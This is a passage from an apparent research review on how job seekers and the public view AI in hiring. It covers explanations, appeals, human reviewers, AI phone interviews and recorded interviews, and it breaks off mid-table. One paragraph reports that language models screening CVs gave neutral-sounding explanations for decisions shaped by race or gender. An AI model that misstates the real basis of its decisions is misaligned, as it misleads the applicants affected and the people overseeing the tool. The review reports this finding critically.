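More complex models can capture more complicated patterns, but people find them harder to understand. The extra complexity improves accuracy only if the data contain such patterns. Van der Veer and colleagues note that in healthcare, relatively simple models sometimes predict just as well. When they do, an organisation loses no accuracy by choosing the model it can explain. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* advises companies to think twice before rejecting simpler models.

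An employer or vendor can test whether a given hiring tool would lose accuracy by being explainable by training a simple model on the same data and comparing the results. A simple model may do well when the data consists of qualifications, licences and years of experience. It is less likely to match a complex one at assessing free text or recorded speech.

Cost may be a bigger obstacle to explaining AI decisions than accuracy. In the ICO's discussions with industry, some senior executives thought organisations could explain their AI decisions but used technical difficulty as an excuse, when the real problem was money and staff. Several jurors also recognised that explanations would cost the recruiting company something. The juries weren't asked to choose between explanations and a vendor's lower price, but jurors who gave up ten points of accuracy for an explanation would probably have given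 up some of the company's money too.

Since 2019, large language models have made it possible to produce a fluent reason for any rejection at almost no cost, but it may not be the real reason. In Karvonen and Marks's tests of CV screening, models gave neutral-sounding explanations for decisions that race or gender had influenced. Data scientists at the ICO's discussions had already warned against explanations that misrepresent a decision to satisfy the person affected. Such an explanation could be worse than none, because an applicant might spend months correcting a weakness that had nothing to do with the rejection.

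The guidance that followed the juries, Project explAIn's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, tells organisations to choose which kinds of explanation to prioritise based on the field, the use and the effect on the individual.

### What job seekers do with explanations

In *Let's Get You Hired*, Bhattacharya and Verbert (2025) built a chatbot that explains how well someone fits a job. The user uploads a CV and a job description and receives a score with reasons. One language model plays a critical recruiter, another plays an encouraging mentor, and a third reconciles their advice. Twenty active job seekers tried the chatbot during interviews of about 45 minutes.

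They mostly used the explanations to plan what to do next. Sixteen valued seeing how their CV compared with the job's requirements, including which missing skills were essential and which were desirable. Fourteen valued advice on tailoring the CV, such as which past projects to mention when changing career. A recent graduate who applied for many jobs wanted a quick score and a few reasons to help decide where to apply. Six people wanted more detail, and one who had scored 75% asked what accounted for the missing 25%.

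Job seekers valued criticism as well as reassurance. Thirteen liked having both the recruiter's and the mentor's views, and nine of them found the recruiter's view more useful because it was more critical. One said harsh feedback could be motivating even if it was worrying.

Participants rated the chatbot as more useful for deciding what to do, more trustworthy and fairer than the ordinary hiring processes they had been through. This comparison favours the chatbot, because it sets a helpful new tool against memories of applications, many of which had presumably ended in rejection. The chatbot also only estimated participants' chances and coached them. It could not reject them, so Bhattacharya and Verbert did not test whether an explanation makes a real rejection easier to accept.

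One of the four job seekers who helped design the chatbot described an experience that shows how much a true explanation can matter. The job seeker, a senior engineer, had been turned down three times for a management job and eventually contacted the hiring manager through LinkedIn. The engineer learned that a human recruiter in HR had seen no management experience in the application, apparently because the recruiter did not understand what the engineer's job title involved. A standard rejection would not have revealed this mistake.

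Explanations that help applicants can also make a tool less accurate. Participants in the ICO's discussions worried that too much detail would let people game the system. If a rejected applicant learns that the software searches for "project management", she can add the phrase to her next CV even if she has never managed a project. The risk is lower when the reason refers to something the employer can check, such as a licence or a work sample.

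## How much do a human decision-maker, an appeal and an audit matter to applicants?

Having a person make the final decision matters to job seekers about as much as cutting a system's wrongful rejections by two-thirds. An appeal matters a little over half as much as a human decision-maker, and a bias audit a quarter as much. These results come from the 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues. It is the most useful evidence on safeguards because it separates the value of each one from the system's performance. The evidence is mixed on whether a human decision-maker makes hiring any better.

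### Choosing between two systems

Wang and colleagues recruited 1,919 Americans who were looking for work, using Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Three-quarters said an AI had evaluated them before. The study was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Each person saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose which of each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. One of the pairs was:

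| Feature | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AI alone | AI suggests, a person decides |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | About 10% | About 30% |
| Explanation | None | Meaningful |
| Opt-out (a person evaluates the applicant from the start) | Available | Available |
| Appeal (a person reviews a rejection) | Available | Available |
| Independent bias audit | Not available | Not available |

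If 200 qualified people apply, System A wrongly rejects 20 and System B wrongly rejects 60, but System B offers a human decision-maker and an explanation.

One person's choice in this pair can't show which feature decided it. But the researchers varied every feature independently, so systems with an appeal had, on average, the same error rates, decision-makers and other safeguards as systems without one. Across all the pairs, people chose 57.9% of the systems that offered an appeal and 42.3% of those that did not. The difference, 15.6 percentage points, is the average effect of offering an appeal.

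| Change to the system | Chosen before the change | Chosen after it | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI alone to AI suggesting and a person deciding | 32.0% | 60.4% | 28.7 |
| From 30% wrongful rejections to 10% | 35.7% | 64.2% | 28.5 |
| From AI alone to AI screening and a person deciding among the rest | 32.0% | 57.5% | 25.7 |
| Adding an appeal | 42.3% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
| Adding an opt-out | 43.5% | 56.5% | 12.9 |
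| Adding an explanation | 43.7% | 56.4% | 12.8 |
| Adding a bias audit | 46.6% | 53.5% | 6.8 |

Some effects differ slightly from the simple subtraction because Wang and colleagues estimated all the features together.

If the effects are additive, System B should beat System A, because the human decision-maker and the explanation together add 41.5 points and the extra wrongful rejections subtract 28.5. Many job seekers would apparently accept a system that makes three times as many mistakes about people like them, provided that a person makes the decision and the applicant is told why.

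These averages don't show how many people prefer a feature, because strong preferences among a few people can produce the same effect as mild preferences among many. The preference for human involvement does seem widespread, since about 77% of participants chose systems with it more often than systems in which AI decided alone, although eight choices per person give only a rough idea of what any individual wants. The effect of human involvement was slightly larger among women (28.9 points) than men (25.3), and about the same whether or not people reported having been evaluated by AI.

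The ranking also depends on the options the researchers offered. If the error rate had ranged from 1% to 50%, accuracy would probably have looked like the most important feature. The safeguards had no drawbacks in the experiment, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. Participants also had to choose one of two systems, even if they wanted no AI. But the features came out in a similar order when Wang and colleagues had people rate how acceptable each system was, which let them reject both.

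### Correcting mistakes or showing respect

Psychologists have two theories of why procedural justice matters to people, and either could explain why applicants value an appeal. The error-correction theory says applicants want an appeal because it could reverse a wrong decision, while the standing theory says they want one because it shows that they count. Knowing only that applicants prefer to have an appeal isn't enough to decide between the theories.

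The two theories differ on whether an appeal should be worth more when a system makes more mistakes. Suppose appeals reverse half of a system's wrongful rejections. Among 200 qualified applicants, that would help 10 people if the system wrongly rejects 10% and 30 people if it wrongly rejects 30%. If applicants valued an appeal only for these reversals, it should be worth three times as much at the higher error rate. An appeal worth 15.6 points on average would then be worth about 8 points at the lower rate and 23 at the higher one. On the standing theory, there is no reason for its value to rise, because being heard is a mark of respect however often the employer gets things wrong.

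Wang and colleagues found that the value of an appeal barely changed:

| Feature | Change in its effect as wrongful rejections rise from 10% to 30% (points) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.1 | −2.0 to +2.2 |
| Opt-out | +0.5 | −1.6 to +2.6 |
| Explanation | +1.0 | −1.1 to +3.0 |
| Bias audit | +1.2 | −0.9 to +3.2 |
| Human involvement | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 |

A small study can miss a real difference, so finding no change does not show that there was none. The researchers decided in advance to treat a change of less than five points either way as negligible, and checked whether the whole confidence interval fell within that limit. It did for the appeal, the opt-out, the explanation and the audit. The five-point limit is a judgement, but the appeal and the opt-out would also have passed a three-point limit.

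The appeal result is the strongest evidence against the error-correction theory because the obvious purpose of an appeal is to correct rejections. The results for the opt-out, the bias audit and the explanation are weaker evidence. An opt-out sends the applicant to a human evaluator, but the experiment gave no error rate for that evaluator. A bias audit checks whether mistakes fall more heavily on some groups, not how many mistakes there are. An explanation helps correct a rejection only if the applicant can act on it.

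Human involvement is harder to interpret. It was worth 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. If people mainly wanted a person to catch the AI's mistakes, its value should have risen with the error rate. But the fall appears only at the highest error rate and is no longer statistically significant under another standard way of analysing the choices, so Wang and colleagues don't conclude that a human decision-maker matters less when errors are common. Human involvement also combines several things an applicant might want: a check on the software, someone with the authority to make exceptions, and the respect implied by a person's attention.

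Comparing the two kinds of human involvement is more revealing. A person can see the applications AI would reject if it only makes suggestions, but not if it screens applicants first. An applicant who wanted a person to catch the software's mistakes should therefore strongly prefer suggestions, especially if the software makes many mistakes. Job seekers preferred suggestions by only 3.0 points, and the margin did not grow as errors became more common. Most of what they valued about human involvement was therefore present even when no person would see the applications AI rejected. Some may not have worked out that screening had this effect, since the description they read was just "AI screens applicants first, human decides".

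### What else could explain the result

The steady value of an appeal is evidence against a simple version of the error-correction theory, but it doesn't prove that applicants were thinking about respect. Wang and colleagues point out that people may trust an appeal less when the system is bad. An employer that tolerates a 30% wrongful rejection rate might not handle appeals carefully either. If so, the greater need for an appeal and the greater doubt about it could cancel out. People might also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the employer was confident in its system, and assumed that the true error rate was lower than the one they were shown.

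Applicants may also value an appeal for a more self-interested reason: they want a second chance at the job whether or not the first decision was correct. The experiment defined errors as rejections of qualified applicants, but an appeal offers a second chance to every rejected applicant, including those who narrowly lost or who lack a qualification and hope the reviewer will overlook it. Its value to them has little to do with the wrongful rejection rate.

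Some participants may also have just counted advantages. Each compared two systems on six features, eight times, and a person in a hurry could pick whichever system had more good features. Each safeguard would then have a consistent effect even if participants had no view about what makes hiring fair. An appeal had more than twice the effect of an audit, so people weren't only counting, but counting could still have played a large part.

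The lowest error rate in the experiment was 10%, so the results can't show whether applicants would still want an appeal if the system never made a mistake. Earlier research gives some reason to think they might. In some of it, having a say mattered to people even when it came too late. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people making forecasts were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its answers, even when the permitted adjustment was too small to make much difference. Some control may be part of what applicants want too.

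The form of an appeal presumably matters too, but the experiment varied only whether there was one. Wang and colleagues cite a lending study in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. In another study they cite, adding a human supervisor to an automated loan decision did not make it seem fairer. Human involvement may have mattered much more to the job seekers than it did in that study because supervising is a weaker role than deciding.

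### Applying without approving

Job seekers were more willing to apply to employers that use AI in hiring decisions than to say those employers had the right to do so. On a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 as the midpoint, their average rating was 3.24 for their intention to apply and 2.85 for the legitimacy of AI hiring.

Participants who rated AI hiring as more legitimate were usually also more willing to apply. Only 7.8% of participants, about 150 people, doubted its legitimacy and intended to apply anyway. A larger number seem to have been lukewarm about both. Still, the gap between the two ratings means that an employer can't treat a steady flow of applications as evidence that applicants approve of how it chooses among them.

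### People who are only watching

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, surveyed about 9,000 Americans, as observers, about decisions to release defendants before trial and to approve bank loans. About 3,000 of them chose between a human and an algorithm in each of ten pairs. For each decision-maker, they saw how many released defendants committed crimes or how many borrowers defaulted, and how often White and minority people were wrongly jailed or refused loans.

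The researchers drew performance figures for humans and algorithms from the same ranges, so the two performed equally well on average. People were still 7.6 points more likely to choose the human for pretrial release and 4.3 points more likely for loans. But most would choose an algorithm over an otherwise identical judge if its crime rate were at least eight points lower.

These gaps are much smaller than the 27 points by which human involvement raised the chance of being chosen in the hiring experiment. People may care more about a human decision-maker when they are the ones being judged, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. Hiring differs from lending, and Bansak and Paulson compared a person with an algorithm, while Wang and colleagues compared a person helped by AI with AI alone. Some job seekers may have thought that a person helped by AI would combine the strengths of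 both. To measure the effect of being the applicant, researchers would have to put the same choice to applicants and observers.

Bansak and Paulson also found a disagreement that the average doesn't show. In the pretrial case, a third of participants believed that algorithms were both fairer and better at preventing crime in the real world, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. The 40% who believed the same about humans chose the human 63% of the time. People apparently kept relying on these beliefs even when they saw performance figures. Job seekers may likewise have preferred a human decision-maker because they assumed that people judge applicants better than software does, whatever error rate the researchers stated.

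The same study may help explain why a bias audit came last among the safeguards. When asked directly about pretrial release, 26% of participants said racial fairness was their top priority, more than the 20% who named avoiding wrongful detention. But eliminating a 20-point racial gap in wrongful detention affected their choices only about as much as cutting the rate by three points for both groups. Participants had to work out the gap themselves from two figures, which may have reduced its influence, but those who spent longer on the survey gave it no more weight.

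Applicants place little value on audits, but that is weak evidence of how much good audits do. An applicant can use an appeal herself, whereas an audit helps her only if the tool disadvantages her group and the employer then fixes the tool. But an audit can reveal that disadvantage, which she couldn't detect from her own rejection.

People in Germany rated a person acting on an automated recommendation as about as fair overall as a person who mostly decided alone, and fairer than an algorithm deciding by itself. For *Humans versus machines* (Kern, Gerdon and colleagues, 2022), 3,930 people read short descriptions of decisions about bank products, jobs, prisoners and unemployment benefits in July 2021, and rated how fair each way of deciding was. They came from a panel recruited at random from the population, which makes the sample more representative than those of the American experiments.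 Participants objected to full automation most strongly in the cases about jobs and prisoners.

The German results are more favourable to AI advice than those of Lavanchy and colleagues. Their participants imagined being applicants and thought a manager's screening much less fair if an algorithm assisted. One reason for the difference may be that even the "mainly human" decisions in the German study used information from a computer program, so participants never rated a process without one. Kern and colleagues note that participants might have answered differently if given a role in the decision.

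People may also feel differently once they know the result. In six experiments reported in *For Me or Against Me?*, people thought an unfavourable decision was fairer when it came from AI than from a human, because they saw AI as unemotional. The difference shrank when the researchers drew attention to AI's biases. The job seekers in the hiring experiment chose a system before anyone had rejected them, and some might find rejection by a person harder to take than rejection by AI.

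### Does a human reviewer improve the decision?

Applicants may get less from a human decision-maker than they expect. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether people correct a racially biased AI. They gave 528 online participants four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to go forward. One candidate was clearly unqualified. The other four were about equally good, with two White candidates and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). Anyone who rejected the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

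For high-status jobs, participants without AI advice favoured White candidates 49% of the time, consistent with no racial preference. That share rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the AI's bias was milder, based on how real language models rank CVs, participants' choices matched it almost exactly. In some cases, even participants who considered the advice poor changed their decisions to follow it.

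The study's design made it easy to defer to the AI. Participants had four equally good candidates and little time, so following the AI was a sensible way to break a tie, and none of them could have seen from a single vacancy that the AI was biased. They also weren't recruiters and had nothing at stake. But real recruiters often have many similar CVs and little time too, and a reviewer looking at one vacancy will miss a bias that only shows up over hundreds of decisions.

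In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. EU Policy Lab (2024), a European Commission team describing the project, reported that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice, so blind trust doesn't seem to have been the reason. Ignoring the AI protects applicants from its bias but not from the reviewer's own. EU Policy Lab (2025) later noted that fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions without eliminating it.

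Reviewers who intervene can make decisions less accurate. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, many of them students in Zurich, to predict American pupils' scores in a maths test. Participants could get an estimate from a statistical model or another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the estimate as it was, and others could change it first.

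People who could change the model's estimate were more confident in their predictions and more willing to use the model. But their changes reduced accuracy overall, and they were least likely to intervene when the estimate was furthest from the truth. This is a problem for anyone who wants human review to serve as quality control. However, predicting a pupil's test score from nine facts suits a statistical model, whereas a recruiter may know things about a job that the software does not.

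Some evidence suggests the same problem occurs in hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, cites a 2018 study by Hoffman and colleagues of 15 service-sector firms that used job tests. Managers who appeared to overrule the test results more often hired people who did worse on average. These managers may have had other problems, such as vacancies that were hard to fill, so the study doesn't prove that overruling the test caused the worse hires. But it does make it harder to assume that managers are mostly correcting the test's mistakes when they overrule it.

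The best evidence in favour of human involvement comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of CVs for people to contact about vacancies. Since 2023 they have also received a list of 100 candidates recommended by AI, which they can use or skip. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies. For each method, it compared the selection rates of women and men in the database as a ratio, where 1 means equal rates.

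| Who selected the candidates | Women's selection rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list and then searched for themselves | 0.85 |

The candidates recruiters contacted from the list were more balanced than the AI's top choices (0.79), and those they then found through their own searches were more balanced still (0.88). Kaya and Bogers suggest that careful consideration produces fairer results, since the balance usually improved at each step from viewing a CV to opening it to contacting the person.

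Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how difficult the vacancy looked, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.85 may partly reflect different kinds of jobs. The ratios also compare all the women and men in the database, who don't all suit the same vacancies, and Jobindex doesn't know who was hired. Even so, these were professionals doing their normal work over more than two years, so the results are useful to weigh against experiments with students and online volunteers.

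The Danish recruiters also had advantages that many reviewers lack. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and ages from them. They viewed an average of about 106 CVs per vacancy and could look beyond the AI's list, while a recruiter who receives only the applications that passed screening cannot reconsider the rest. Kaya and Bogers also cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI, apparently because people put in less effort when the AI is very good. A more accurate tool could therefore leave applicants with a less attentive reviewer.

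How the software presents its assessment may matter too. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes a system that Catalan prisons use to predict whether inmates will reoffend. Staff see the system's assessment, then press a button to confirm or change it, and they agree with it 96.8% of the time. Because they never have to record their own view first, the assessment can easily become their starting point. An employer could avoid this in appeals by having the reviewer read the application and reach a judgement before seeing the AI's score. That would take longer, but a rejected applicant who asks for a person's opinion presumably wants one that the software hasn't influenced.

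## What do applicants gain, and do they choose AI when they can?

Applicants can gain from AI interviews, and some choose them. In an experiment with call-centre jobs in the Philippines, 9.7% of applications led to a job offer when an AI conducted the interview, compared with 8.7% when a recruiter did. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI. But in an American experiment, only 40% of applicants completed a recorded interview, while 68% completed a live one with a person.

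### Who benefits from the time saved

People who favour AI hiring tools argue that their speed benefits applicants as well as employers. Software can read every application, interview people at night or on a Sunday, and give them an answer sooner. Critics usually reply that employers keep the savings, because they need fewer recruiters while applicants do at least as much work as before.

An employer that saves recruiters' time with AI can use that time for more interviews and quicker replies, or it can spend less on recruiters. Opinion polls can't show which of these employers choose. Field experiments, in which researchers randomly vary how a real employer treats applicants, are more useful.

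### An AI interviewer for call-centre jobs

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications for entry-level jobs that paid about $280 to $435 a month, more than the local minimum wage. The researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applications to three groups: 13,557 to an interview with a recruiter, 40,103 to an interview with an AI that spoke to applicants by phone, and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

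The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask follow-up questions. It began by telling applicants that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. Applicants then took a test of English and reasoning. A recruiter reviewed everything and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of applications that led to | Recruiter interviewed | AI interviewed | Relative increase |
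|---|---|---|---|
| A job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Starting the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still being in the job after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applications, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still there a month later. These differences are too large to be chance. Only 15% of the firm's recruiters had predicted more offers.

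Among people who accepted a job offer, those whom the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to work there for at least 30 days, because more of them started the job. Among those who started, the paper's figures show that about 82% stayed for a month in both groups. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* mistakenly applies the 6% to people who started the job.

The extra hires do not seem to have been worse employees. Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), the revised version of the paper, reports that the people hired were no less productive. Jabarian says in Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* that the retention advantage lasted up to four months.

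One likely reason for the extra offers is that the AI let more applicants finish the interview. Recruiters cut interviews short much more often, usually because the applicant did not meet some requirement. Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Recruiters also gave higher scores to interviews the AI had conducted, mainly because they gave fewer of them the lowest mark. They knew which interviews the AI had conducted, and may have been more lenient towards someone on a recording than towards someone they had spoken to themselves.

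Applicants asked the AI fewer questions than they asked recruiters. Jabarian and Henkel see this as an advantage of the AI, because applicants who asked recruiters more questions were less likely to get an offer. But applicants can also use an interview to learn about the job.

The results carry over best to jobs like call-centre work. Call-centre staff talk to strangers on the phone in English, so a phone interview with an AI resembles the job. The firm also did little screening before the interview, and it needed so many staff that recruiters could make an offer to anyone who was good enough. An employer with one vacancy can't make 12% more offers, so an AI interviewer might change who gets that job but would not help applicants as a group. The experiment did not test CV screening or let AI make any decisions. Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review that today's voice AI probably suits high-volume,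 structured roles best.

After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG. The post is a reason for some caution about the results but not for dismissing them, because the researchers had registered their plans in advance and the firm had no part in the analysis.

### Faster interviews, slower answers

The AI could call at any hour, and applicants got interviews sooner. Among people who applied remotely and went on to start work, the median wait for a first interview attempt was about eight hours with the AI and 12 with a recruiter. But recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not conducted. The median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days for the AI group and 2.6 days for the recruiter group. From application to first day at work, the medians were 22 days for the AI group and 19 for the recruiter group, a borderline difference that could be due to chance.

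So successful applicants didn't get the promised faster answers in this case, because they waited for the review instead of the interview. The figures don't cover rejected applicants, so they can't show whether those applicants heard sooner, which is what many people who complain about silence from employers want.

The employer may not have saved much either. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an interview by a recruiter costs about $2.48 at Philippine wages, while an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, plus a set-up fee. They estimate that a recruiter's interview would cost $6.37 in a high-wage country. An employer there would save much more by using AI, but would have no particular reason to share the savings with applicants.

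Applicants bore more of the burden in two experiments on micro1, an online recruitment platform. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), two of whom work for micro1, advertised four technical jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes. The 1,108 people who completed it spent roughly 650 hours on it in total. Recruiters received a report on each interview, with a link to the recording and transcript that recruiters on the platform rarely use.

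The reports helped recruiters choose. Of the candidates they shortlisted with the reports, 46% passed a final interview with a hiring manager who did not know which recruiters had seen the reports, compared with 29% for recruiters who had only CVs and an automated CV score. The recruiters with reports also chose people who had weaker CV scores but showed stronger skills in the interview, so some applicants with unimpressive CVs must have benefited. Historical data from the platform suggest that AI interviews are most useful for assessing junior candidates, because recruiters learn least from their CVs.

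In the second experiment, one advert for a junior software engineer drew 34,493 applications, so recruiters in both groups had to rely on shortcuts. Recruiters without AI interviews could use the CV score, while those with AI interviews could concentrate on applicants who had completed the interview and passed the platform's threshold. A person still looks at only some of the applications, even if AI "reads" them all.

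### Choosing the AI interviewer

In the Philippine experiment, 10,255 of the 13,079 applicants who made a choice picked the AI interviewer. That is strong evidence that most of them had no deep objection to talking to an AI, but weaker evidence that they preferred it to a person, because the AI could interview them immediately, while a recruiter needed an appointment. Also, if remote applicants did not respond to the invitation in time, the AI called them, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted.

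Among remote applicants, 82% chose the AI, compared with 69% of those who applied in person at a recruitment centre, where a recruiter asked them which they wanted. The lower figure is probably the better guide to what people prefer when convenience matters less, although recruiters may have steered some applicants.

Even among applicants who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65% chose it for the interview, compared with 77% of those who expected to benefit, so liking AI in general was not the main reason. People who chose the AI scored slightly lower in the English and reasoning tests. Perhaps some expected an AI interview to be less intimidating or easier to do well in, but the researchers did not ask.

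Applicants interviewed by AI rated the interview about as fair as those interviewed by a recruiter did, and felt about as strongly that the interviewer valued their time, but they found the AI less natural. Of those interviewed by AI, 3.3% felt that the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a recruiter. These results are more favourable to AI than the surveys in which Americans recalled feeling less respected in AI interviews, and random assignment makes the comparison between AI and recruiters more reliable. But only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it, and those who disliked the AI enough to give up were presumably less likely to respond. About 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to it, and another 7% ended in technical failure.

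### Who completes the application

Applicants can also reject AI by abandoning an application partway through. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) tested this with 726 people who applied for a web developer job in the United States in the winter of 2021–22. The researchers asked everyone to type answers to the same five questions, and told some that AI would assess their answers and others that a hiring team would.

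Telling applicants that AI would assess them raised the share of women who completed the application from 52% to 69%, but lowered the share of men from 60% to 48%. The two effects largely cancelled out, and the overall difference could be due to chance. The experiment included only about 170 women, so the exact size of the effect on women is uncertain. In a separate survey of 129 people in the American tech workforce, women expected more bias against themselves from human assessors than from AI, while men expected no difference. This is a plausible explanation for why women and men responded differently.

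A larger experiment by mostly the same researchers did not find this pattern. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomly assigned 3,296 applicants for American tech jobs in 2024 to different next steps. Some only had to click a link to confirm they were still interested. Others had a live interview on Zoom, or recorded answers to five questions without an interviewer, with up to two minutes for each answer.

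| Next step | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 85% |
| Live interview with a person | 68% |
| Recorded audio, assessed by people | About 44% |
| Recorded audio, assessed by AI | About 42% |
| Recorded video, assessed by people | About 39% |
| Recorded video, assessed by AI | About 36% |

Applicants told that AI would assess their recordings were only about three percentage points less likely to complete them, a difference that could be due to chance, and men and women reacted alike. The main deterrent was having to make a recording at all. Women were five points less likely than men to complete one, regardless of who would assess it. Even among the quarter of applicants with the best CV scores, 89% clicked the link but only 40% made a recording. The researchers invited just 94 people to a live interview, so the 68% is imprecise, but a gap of 28 points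 is too large to put down to chance.

To find out why, the researchers asked 606 people with suitable skills to imagine receiving one of the two invitations. Those who imagined a recorded interview guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for a live one. Participants also rated the recorded interview as less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8 for the live one. Their guesses make sense, because a live interview takes up an interviewer's time, so an invitation to one is better news.

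The Philippine applicants may have been more willing because their AI held a conversation. That can't be the whole explanation, since three-quarters of the people micro1 invited to a conversational AI interview did not complete it. Length probably matters too. The median AI interview in the Philippines took under ten minutes, about a quarter of the time micro1 asked for.

### When both sides use AI

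Applicants who write CVs and cover letters with AI spend less time on each application and can send more. Suppose 200 people want 100 similar jobs and each sends ten applications. Each employer gets 20, so each application has a 5% chance of success. If AI lets everyone send 50, each employer gets 100, and the chance falls to 1%. Applicants are no better off on average, because there are still 100 jobs. But anyone who still sends only ten has about a fifth of their previous chance of getting a job. Applicants therefore have to send more to keep up, and employers have to get through five times as many applications.

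AI also makes the applications less useful. Aka and colleagues point out that CVs written with language models may have similar phrasing and keywords. A tool that matches CVs to a job description then favours applicants who used a similar tool to write theirs.

This escalation gives each employer more reason to adopt AI, because one employer can't read 34,493 CVs or persuade applicants to send fewer. It is a weaker argument that AI benefits society, because AI created some of the work it now saves. If anyone can produce a good CV in a minute, employers also have more reason to use interviews and work samples, which test whether people can do what they claim. About 21% of the people who completed micro1's interview for the software job had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent expert who checked 60 recordings agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about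 whether people had a skill.

A demanding interview also discourages people from applying for every job. That could help those who most want the job, and Aka and colleagues found some sign of this. Five months later, people who had completed the AI interview, even those who had failed it, were more likely to report a new job on LinkedIn than people who had dropped out (21% to 23%, compared with 16%). The drawback is that a demanding interview takes up applicants' time.

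The escalation leads to complaints of a double standard. An employer may use AI to write its advert, sort the replies and conduct the interview, then reject a candidate for using AI to write a cover letter. Recruiters may also mistake real candidates for AI. *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning candidates away for this reason. That doesn't tell us how many candidates lost out, since a recruiter might have done this once or every week.

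In the Omni RMS survey, British job seekers used AI in their applications, but many trusted people more than AI to judge them. This double standard is partly justified, because a candidate who polishes a CV with AI isn't deciding anyone else's future. Using AI to invent experience is harder to defend, because it harms honest applicants as well as the employer.

### Why people who object still apply

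Most people in YouGov's British poll objected to employers using AI to narrow down applicants, yet most of the Philippine applicants chose an AI interviewer. Much of this difference comes from what each group was asked. The British respondents were judging a practice in which software might reject people, while the Philippine applicants were choosing whether an AI or a person would interview them for ten minutes, knowing that a person would make the decision. The alternative to AI also differed. TechRadar reports that 70% of people in YouGov's poll would prefer a face-to-face interview to a video call, so part of the objection to AI interviews may be an objection to any remote interview. For most of the Philippine applicants, the interview with a person was also a phone call.

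The two groups also live in different countries, and most of the British group had probably never had an AI interview. Trying one may reassure people. The Philippine ratings are consistent with that, but the researchers did not ask the same applicants their opinion before and after the interview, so they can't show that anyone's mind changed.

Need is another reason to apply. One woman told Pew that she would apply because she needed a job, and the job seekers in the conjoint experiment by Wang and colleagues were more willing to apply to employers that use AI than to call the practice legitimate. People who already have a job can be choosier, as Cawley (2026) describes in *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews*. In the American survey about imagined invitations, however, people who expected more interviews or better pay elsewhere were no less likely to say they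 would complete a recorded interview. Need may therefore explain less than it seems to, although saying yes to an imagined invitation commits them to nothing.

People can also overstate their willingness. Respondents in that survey rated their likelihood of completing a recorded interview at 8.0 out of 10 on average, but only 40% of the real applicants completed one. *It would make me think twice about applying* (Hale, 2026) describes workers pushing back at companies that insist on AI interviews, though people who think twice may still apply.

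Employers should not treat an application as consent to AI assessment, because consent requires that applicants know about the AI and can refuse it without losing their chance of the job. Often neither condition holds. Even accepting a job offer is weak evidence that someone approved of the process. In the Philippines, 92% of people accepted their offers after an AI interview and 94% after a human one, presumably because they wanted the work.

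The applicants who could choose their interviewer came much closer to giving consent, but only to an AI interview followed by a human decision. Even they had to wait longer for a human interviewer. To find out whether applicants accept its AI interviewer, an employer could offer human interviews as soon as AI ones and count how many applicants choose them.

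## Do views differ between social groups and countries?

Social groups differ mostly in how strongly they object to AI in hiring. In the United States, people with higher incomes and more education are more willing to let AI review applications, and White adults are the least willing to apply to an employer that uses it. But in every group Pew Research Center compared, more people were unwilling to apply than willing. Differences between countries are harder to establish because the national polls asked different questions.

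### Income, education and class

These figures come from Pew's December 2022 survey. Middle-income households are those with between two-thirds of the median income and twice the median.

| Group | Favour AI review of applications | Oppose it | Not sure | Oppose AI making the final decision | Would not want to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
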